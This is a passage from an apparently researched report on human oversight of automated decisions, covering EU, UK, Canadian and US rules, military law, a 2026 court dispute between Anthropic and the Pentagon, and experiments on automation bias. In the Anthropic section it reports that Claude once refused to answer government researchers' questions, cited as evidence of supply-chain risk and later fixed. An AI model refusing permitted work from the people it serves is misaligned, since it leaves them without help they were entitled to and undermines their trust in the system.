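Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. The memorandum does not bind the states, which run Medicaid, food stamps and most criminal courts. Because it is not a statute, a later administration can withdraw it, as the current administration did with the 2024 memorandum that preceded it.

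In the version of the housing benefit office where a clerk approves a recommended debt, whether a rule applies can depend on what triggers it. The table assumes that each rule applies to that office.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | What people must do | Does it cover the clerk who approves a recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision "based solely" on automated processing | Carry out a real review, or provide the safeguards attached to an exception | Only if the approval is a token gesture, or perhaps if the clerk draws strongly on a score |
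| EU AI Act, Article 14 | AI in a listed high-risk use | Oversee the system, with the means to understand, disregard, reverse and stop it | Yes, if the software is AI, once the duty applies |
| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Intervene when the affected person seeks it | Only if the clerk's part is not meaningful |
| Canadian directive | A system that assists or replaces judgment in an administrative decision | Make the final decision at the two higher impact levels | Yes |
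| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output that is a principal basis for a significant decision | Oversee the system, and review decisions on appeal where appropriate | Yes, if the recommendation is a principal basis |

### Human duties in war

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and M-25-21 excludes national security systems. Armed forces instead follow the law of war. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, observe proportionality and take feasible precautions. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, the treaty that sets out these duties most fully, places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States has not joined the treaty, but the Pentagon's law of war manual likewise treats the rules on attacks as binding people, not weapons.

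A commander cannot defend against a charge of unlawful attack by blaming the software. But the law does not specify how much of the reasoning the commander must do alone. Commanders have long relied on reports from scouts, sensors and staff, and the law does not forbid relying on a program in the same way. The legal question is whether a reasonable commander would have trusted the program, given what was known about its accuracy in such conditions.

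The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It does not ban these weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. US officials have explained that the appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a person does not have to approve each engagement.

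The directive does not directly govern software that informs a strike decision. Suppose a program searches surveillance data, ranks buildings as likely command posts and recommends one for attack. If an officer approves the recommendation and sends an ordinary aircraft, no machine has selected and engaged a target in the directive's sense. The law of war still binds the officer, and the Pentagon has broad principles on responsible AI, but the directive's requirement about human judgment over weapons does not cover the program. The AI Act would treat a comparable recommendation in a benefits office as high-risk.

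The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2021, it called on states to prohibit those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For all others, it recommended human supervision, the ability to switch the weapon off, and limits on the kinds of target, the duration and area of operation, and the situations of use. Although its proposed bans cover only weapons, the ICRC has also warned about software that supports targeting decisions, which it thinks should assist human judgment without replacing it.

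States have discussed such a treaty in a United Nations expert group in Geneva since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Its mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026. The group's 2025 draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It described the weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. This description again leaves out programs that only propose targets.

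The UN General Assembly in New York can act by majority. In December 2024 it adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain generally, a subject broad enough to include decision support. A year later it voted by a large majority to urge the Geneva group to complete its work with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against. Neither resolution is binding.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

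In 2026 American courts had to consider what happens when a supplier wants tighter limits than the government's own. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was one of four companies that signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the military and national security agencies reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber work. Anthropic wanted to exclude its use in fully autonomous weapons, because it considered today's models too unreliable, and in mass domestic surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights.

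Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the appeal court's opinion, reports that Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept and that the company refused a day early. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered it removed from military systems within 180 days.

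Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In August a federal judge in California found "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government under the other statute. According to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority required only a reasonable finding of risk, not bad intent by the company. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. The department feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate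 during active operations.

The evidence had weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had fixed the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

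On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling could discourage AI developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Unless the full court steps in, the September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems.

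Both sides could appeal to human judgment. In the Pentagon's view, an officer answerable to an elected government should decide how to use a lawful tool, not a supplier whose model might refuse halfway through an operation. Anthropic objected to letting a model that makes mistakes fire without a person in between. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so a contract for any lawful use would have allowed some of what the company wanted to exclude. Neither court decided how much human judgment a weapon needs, because the cases concerned procurement law and the Constitution. Anthropic's two exceptions did not cover analysis and planning, which can shape a strike long before anyone fires.

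### Green's critique of human oversight

Nearly all these rules depend on a person who can tell when a machine is wrong or has overlooked something. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly cannot do this reliably. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of public algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions or attached conditions to them, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

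The collection was not a random sample. Ten of the documents concern American risk scores in criminal justice and child protection, so the counts do not show how common each approach is worldwide. Green found that the policies rarely cited research showing that human oversight works, and that those that did discuss research usually expressed doubts.

Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover most of the systems that anger the public, because a person already makes the final decision in courts and child-protection agencies. Green also argues that giving officials discretion does not help if they follow bad recommendations and reject good ones, and interprets most experiments as showing that they do.

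The documents that require "meaningful" human involvement do not define the term, but they imply that overseers should understand how the system works, weigh all the relevant information, and have the authority to disagree with its output. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong outputs more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check. If these findings are right, the AI Act's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias will achieve little on its own.

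In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a risk score for reoffending, when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

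This slightly overstates the problem, since a score could change a judge's decision in a close case without determining the decision in every case. But the court offered no way for others to tell these situations apart, and judges may not notice how much a score has influenced them.

Green also argues that oversight rules protect the people who choose the system. The Austrian employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" for staff. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but they had not chosen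 the system. This does not settle who should answer for the harm, but a rule that focuses on the last human in the chain makes it easy to overlook the people who chose the system.

Green proposes institutional oversight, under which an agency must justify a system before using it, instead of relying on oversight of each decision. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban police facial recognition, for example, no matter how accurate it became. For permitted uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm can do most or all of the decision-making. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people should keep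 deciding alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

Under Green's proposal, any agency that wanted to combine people and software would have to test the combination, first on members of the public in a laboratory and then on practitioners. It would have to keep monitoring the system after launch, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. It would also have to publish its justification and win approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

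The proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency that claims its safeguard works, and the evidence suggests it belongs there. The proposal would also be expensive to follow. A large welfare ministry can afford two rounds of experiments, but a small town would have to rely on results from places where clerks work under different conditions. Approval by elected officials may not protect unpopular groups, because a council may willingly approve an aggressive search for benefit fraud.

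Newer rules address part of the critique. The SCHUFA ruling and M-25-21 both take into account a system's influence on a decision, so organizations can no longer easily avoid the rules by having a person sign off. M-25-21 also requires testing a system before deployment, but neither it nor Article 14 requires testing officials and software together.

### What human review still provides

Green's evidence is mostly about prediction. People who override a well-tested estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend tend to make it less accurate. This does not show that officials do worse with an algorithm than without one, and Green accepts that algorithmic advice can improve human predictions. The evidence also does not measure what many defenders of human review care about most.

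The philosopher and computer scientist Reuben Binns, whom Green cites, argued in 2020 that treating someone justly as an individual requires human judgment. A statistical model treats a claimant like others who share her recorded features, while a person with discretion can consider a reason that nobody recorded. Accuracy scores do not capture the value of considering such reasons.

Green agrees that such discretion is valuable but doubts that adding a human to an algorithm preserves it. A score may draw attention to whatever it measures, so a judge who sees a risk score may unintentionally give more weight to risk and less to the defendant's family. This is a serious objection to showing officials a score before they decide, but a weaker objection to appeals, where the claimant can choose what to show the reviewer.

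An appeal also requires less skill from the human than routine oversight. A clerk who approves recommendations has to spot the wrong ones among hundreds that look alike. A reviewer on appeal has one case, a person who explains what went wrong, and perhaps a payslip that the system lacked. The reviewer need not be better than the software at predicting overpayments in general. Appeals produce reasons that a court can examine, and a run of successful appeals can reveal a faulty rule.

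Green replies that a right to human review puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. Legislators could reduce that burden by requiring the letter to disclose that software proposed the debt and by forbidding the office to collect during a review. Without such rules, the claimant may lose her flat before anyone reads the payslip. Even with them, some people will pay money they do not owe because they assume the office is right, and for them the only human check is the clerk who approved the recommendation.

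## Experiments in which people receive a machine's recommendation

In an experiment, researchers can plant wrong recommendations and count how many people follow them. This is harder in a working office, where nobody has a complete list of the wrong recommendations. Researchers can also compare people who have a machine's advice with people who do the same task without it.

### Errors of omission and commission

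Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that recommended actions. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events over eight sessions. Half of the students had an aid that announced each event and which button to press.

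The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events. It gave no prompt for six, and for another six it gave a prompt that the gauges or map contradicted. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students could have caught every failure by looking carefully at the screen.

People make an error of omission when they miss an event because the machine did not flag it, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong prompt despite evidence against it. A benefits clerk makes the first error by never opening a file that the software did not flag, and the second by approving a debt that a payslip in the file disproves. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of the wrong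 prompts, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. Skitka's averages break down as follows:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events with no prompt from the aid | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong prompt from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
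| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. The comparison slightly favours the students without the aid, who had no wrong prompts to follow and so could hardly fail those six events. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how serious the errors are. The experiment counted every event equally, but one missed engine fire would outweigh eleven missed map points.

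Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine, although they later wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

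Skitka's group also tested several remedies on another 144 students. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each prompt reduced errors of either kind. Telling students that they must verify every prompt did not clearly help either. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission.

This gives some support to the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias, though the trained students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong prompts. It is weaker evidence against the Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match, because the second student in each crew was also doing multiplication problems and did not give a separate answer.

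### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Few of these experiments had used a military task before *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

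In each test round, the participant first gave an answer. In most rounds, the participant then received advice and could keep the answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. They chose at random whether the advice was right. In the few rounds without advice, the first answer was final.

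When people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, researchers can see what the advice changed. If someone sees wrong advice straight away and gives a wrong answer, the advice may have misled them, or they may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. But answering first may also make people more independent than they would be in ordinary office work, because it gives them a view to defend. A clerk who opens a file and finds "recover 180" has not yet committed to one.

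Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn focused on how this varied with people's background in AI, which they measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for people with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers' explanation is that people who know a little about AI overestimate it, while people who know a lot also know its limits.

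However, some people changed a wrong answer to a right one, so a changed answer is not necessarily an error. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly during practice. Horowitz and Kahn looked at the cases where these people either corrected a mistake on good advice or abandoned a right answer on bad advice. Corrections made up about 50 per cent of these cases among people with little AI background and nearly 70 per cent among those with more. There is little evidence on real experts, since only 25 of some 9,000 respondents got both questions in the AI knowledge quiz fully right.

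Most participants were also bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who does little better than guessing has good reason to accept advice from an adviser described as extensively tested. That person is more like a new clerk who cannot check a recommendation than an experienced clerk who ignores a payslip.

### West Point cadets

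In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only for AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer themselves.

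| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets followed it about one time in twelve, and civilians more than one time in six. The cadets' advantage may be larger than these figures suggest, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. If the cadets' first answers were right more often, as they were during practice, wrong advice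 had more chances to mislead them.

Kahn and colleagues count it as algorithm aversion when a person does not change their answer after correct advice, and cadets and civilians were about equal on that measure. The advice was correct in about half of the trials, so 44 per cent of all trials is nearly nine in ten of those with correct advice. That is too many to be aversion alone, and the count appears to include people whose first answer was already right. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer. The figures therefore do not show that cadets reject good advice as readily as civilians do.

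The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

It is less clear that military education explains the gap. The civilian data date from 2022, when few people had used the kind of chatbot that became common over the next three years. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of people's first answers, but the earlier study found that their background in AI affects how they respond to the advice. The civilians also came from nine countries, and fewer of them had studied science or engineering. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background, practice scores, age and sex. But AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which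 weakens the case that lessons about AI made the difference.

An experiment like this can show whether people keep a correct answer when a machine contradicts it, but it is much weaker evidence of how commanders behave in war. The typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, which is too short to test the effects of fatigue or of the complacency that can follow weeks of good advice. No superior was waiting for a decision, and nobody would die if it was wrong. Each picture also had a right answer, whereas a commander deciding whether expected civilian deaths are excessive has no guide for checking the machine's recommendation. Kahn and colleagues add that training individuals well is not enough if an army's procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants.

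### Risk scores and race

The main public-sector experiments test predictions about people, where the correct answer is less obvious. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people recruited online to read short profiles of 25 American criminal defendants and estimate the chance that each, if released before trial, would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. About half of the participants also saw a risk score, which the researchers had built to resemble those used in American courts. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the researchers knew the actual outcomes.

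Participants earned more for better estimates. The score for each estimate was

1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 if not. Someone who estimated 30 per cent for a defendant who caused no trouble scored 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If the defendant did violate the terms, the same estimate scored 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

People averaged 0.756 without the risk score and 0.786 with it, while the risk score alone scored 0.807. The share of defendants wrongly rated as likely violators fell from 17.7 per cent to 14.8 per cent when people saw the risk score, but using the risk score alone would have reduced it to 10.1 per cent. The advice improved people's forecasts, but they would have done better still by adopting it unchanged. None of these forecasts was very good. Answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.75, and answering 30 per cent every time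 would have scored about 0.79 if the sample matched the full data, in which 29.8 per cent of defendants violated the terms.

Participants could not tell when to trust the score. Their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw, and those most confident in their own estimates tended to do worse. On average, participants gave the score about 60 per cent of the weight and their own judgment about 40 per cent, but the few who copied the score did best.

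The score did not use race, but the profiles included it. When the score was higher than the average estimate of people working without it, it raised participants' estimates by 26 per cent more for black defendants than for white ones, relative to the gap between the score and that average. When the score was lower, it had the same effect for both groups. Participants also gave estimates above the score 30 per cent of the time for black defendants and 22 per cent of the time for white defendants.

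Race itself did not explain that second difference once Green and Chen controlled for the defendants' criminal records. Participants raised their estimates for people with more previous arrests and convictions, which the score already included. Black defendants had more of both on average. Someone can therefore add to a racial disparity while believing they are only taking a criminal record seriously.

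The effects on individual estimates were fairly small. When the score was the higher of the two, it raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and on one way of counting, that difference could be due to chance. The participants were not judges, so trials with working judges and social workers are a better guide to what happens in courts and child-protection offices.

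In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) studied decisions rather than predictions to examine Green's concern that a risk score crowds out other considerations. According to Government Technology, participants who used the scores gave risk a higher priority, which widened the gap between decisions about black and white defendants, and they did not seem to notice the shift. A more accurate score would not solve this, because officials may still give it too much weight.

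Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people are more likely to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), they report three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about school teachers' jobs. In the first, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, replicated that result and also found that people were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group.

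The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this selective pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the two researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. That is plausible, but a single survey cannot show whether the officials had changed or had never followed advice selectively. The two null results on automation bias show only that an algorithm was no more persuasive than an expert, so people could still have relied too much on both.

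### People and machines together

Green and Chen's result, that people with advice did better than people alone but worse than the machine alone, is common. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone. But they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, a difference usually considered small.

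Within that average, the combination tended to beat both the people and the AI alone where the people were better to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the results worse where the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when advice about it is wrong. The losses came mainly in tasks that required choosing between options, as a clerk does with a recommendation, while tasks that involved creating something showed more gains.

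In principle, a person who is less accurate than a machine can still improve its results by catching its errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,886 questions on subjects including specialist knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. They gave the questions to more than 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. On the test questions used for the main comparison, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the majority answer of a few people was right 49.9 per cent of the time.

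The model was wrong and the people were right on 8.9 per cent of the questions. Using the people's answers on those questions and the model's on the rest would therefore have raised accuracy to almost 78 per cent. The best method tested, which sent a question to people when the model's confidence was low, reached only 69.3 per cent. It got about four more questions right out of 952 than the model alone, a gain far too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The method helped so little because the model's confidence was about as high when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence did not help to identify its errors at all.

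Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7 per cent. But most of the improvement came on questions the model had got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model had got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. People had mostly learned to agree with the model, so they were of little use as a check on it.

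Professionals might do better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice, and 20 of them used novices. Efforts to improve people's reliance on AI had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. An agency therefore can't assume that adding explanations or warnings to its software will help its own staff.

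### Why accurate systems can make rare errors harder to catch

A more accurate system makes fewer errors, but it can also make people worse at catching the ones that remain. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Checking files feels worthwhile to a clerk who finds a mistake every morning, but it begins to feel like a waste of time after a month without one.

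Sometimes it is one. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches a wrong one, *L* the harm that a wrong one does, and *c* the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that a check costs 10, catches 80 per cent of errors, and prevents a harm of 500 each time it catches one. Checking every file is worthwhile only if more than 2.5 per cent of recommendations are wrong. Below that rate, approving them without looking is reasonable. But if a wrong recommendation makes someone lose their home, a harm of 50,000, checking is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 0.025 per cent, or one file in 4,000. The value of checking therefore depends on both the error rate and the severity of the harm, but a clerk's attention depends largely on how often checks find errors.

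The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise. Testing tends to remove the obvious ones, such as a debt larger than the claimant's income, and leave those that look like correct recommendations. If the system's confidence is the same for these errors as for correct recommendations, as GPT-5-mini's was, the clerk cannot use it to decide which files need a closer look.

A more accurate system can still leave fewer people with a wrong demand, even if the clerk catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose that one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and the clerk catches 60, while a better one makes ten and the clerk catches two. The better system leaves eight people with a wrong demand instead of 40, although the clerk catches only 20 per cent of its errors. The office would be wrong to assume that the clerk still catches 60 per cent and tell the public that only four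 wrong demands get through. Before relying on the clerk as a safeguard, the office would have to plant some wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the clerk stops.

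## Experiments with tools that show evidence or options

If an office doubts that its clerks can catch wrong recommendations, its software could instead show them evidence, several opinions or a list of possible actions, and let them reach their own answer. Researchers have tested several such designs, mostly on people recruited online to judge things like house prices and used cars. The US Air Force has tested software that proposes options to battle managers, who direct forces during an operation.

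### Evidence for and against a hypothesis

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) introduces "evaluative AI", in which a person proposes a hypothesis and the tool shows the evidence for and against it without naming an answer. Miller compares ordinary decision software to a friend called Bluster, who always gives an opinion, however unsure, and then defends it. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. At one talk where Miller's audience had to choose between the two, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

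The proposal draws on research into how experts decide. They tend to use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely explanations, and good experts then look for evidence for and against each one. A recommendation can end this search early by fixing attention on one answer. In the benefits office, a clerk who suspects that the employer paid February's wages late would enter that explanation and see which facts in the file fit it. Miller intends the design for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore, so it would not suit a clerk with two minutes for each file.

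The tool also needs a way to measure how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the weight of evidence, which for evidence *e* and hypothesis *h* is

log[P(*e*|*h*) / P(*e*|not *h*)]

The top of the fraction is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose February's recorded pay is unusually low in 60 per cent of cases where the employer paid late and in 20 per cent of other cases. The ratio is 3, so the weight is ln 3, or about 1.1. Because the weight is positive, the low figure supports the clerk's idea; a negative weight would count against it.

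Because the weights are logarithms, the tool can add them. Suppose the employer has a good payment record, which is true in 10 per cent of late-wage cases and 40 per cent of the others. That fact has a weight of ln(0.1/0.4), about −1.4, which brings the total to −0.3, slightly against late wages. Adding the weights assumes that the two facts are independent once you know whether the wages were late. If they are not, the tool counts some of the same information twice.

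The weight also does not reflect how likely the hypothesis was to begin with. In the earlier example of the overpayment system, overpaid claimants were 18 times as likely to be flagged as other claimants, which gives a flag a weight of ln 18, or about 2.9. Yet only about 15 per cent of the flags were right. A clerk who saw the weight without the starting odds could badly overestimate the chance that a flag was right.

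Le and colleagues tested their approach on 302 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence. A third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, without the model's answer. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

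| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Green and Chen's scoring rule subtracts the squared gap from 1, but the Brier score does not, so lower scores are better. The third group had the best score, by a small but statistically clear margin, and took no longer than the others. None of the groups did well compared with the 0.25 that someone would score by claiming 50 per cent confidence in every answer.

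Showing people evidence on all three prices instead of a recommendation reduced their agreement with the model by 20.6 percentage points when it was wrong and by 6.6 points when it was right. Evidence is the better choice if the model is wrong half the time. On these figures, the two effects would cancel out if the model were wrong about 24 per cent of the time, and a recommendation would be better if the model were wrong less often than that. The break-even error rate is probably somewhat higher, because people who avoided the model's wrong answer could still choose the other wrong price.

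Evidence can mislead people even when the tool makes no recommendation. For one house, the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the right answer was high. The evidence comes from the same model that would have made the recommendation, so hiding the recommendation does not remove the model's mistakes.

This was not quite a test of Miller's proposal, because participants saw the evidence on every price instead of choosing a hypothesis to examine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that is closer to the proposal. The user uploads a picture of a skin lesion, picks one of seven diagnoses, and sees which features of the image support it or count against it. The researchers measured the accuracy of the underlying models, but not whether the tool helps doctors.

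### Answering before seeing the advice

A simpler remedy keeps the recommendation but delays it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions of what they called cognitive forcing, in which people had to answer before seeing the machine's advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or ask to see it. According to Miller, these designs slightly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations compared with giving explanations, but made no clear difference to overall performance. Participants also liked them least, although the audience at Miller's talk had preferred Prudence, so tools that make people think may become less appealing once people have to use them.

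Answering first can also make people too stubborn. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets from earlier experiments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. When advice contradicted people's own judgment, they adopted it only 34 per cent of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues propose that the first person should never see the machine's answer. The person and the AI judge each case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice either, breaks the tie. Suppose each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. The chance of a right final answer is

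*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *pq*(1 − *p*)

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and the third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. If people are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, the method gives the right answer 82.6 per cent of the time, which is better than the AI alone. If people are right only 60 per cent of the time, the method's accuracy falls to 74.4 per cent, and the office would get more right answers from the AI alone.

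The researchers tested the method by pairing people's existing answers on a computer. The data contained more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, and the method beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. These data don't show whether it works in an office, where clerks might learn to guess what the machine will say.

The gain depended on the AI being right 77 per cent of the time. The method was about 10 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that some cases are hard for both people and machines, so their errors are not independent.

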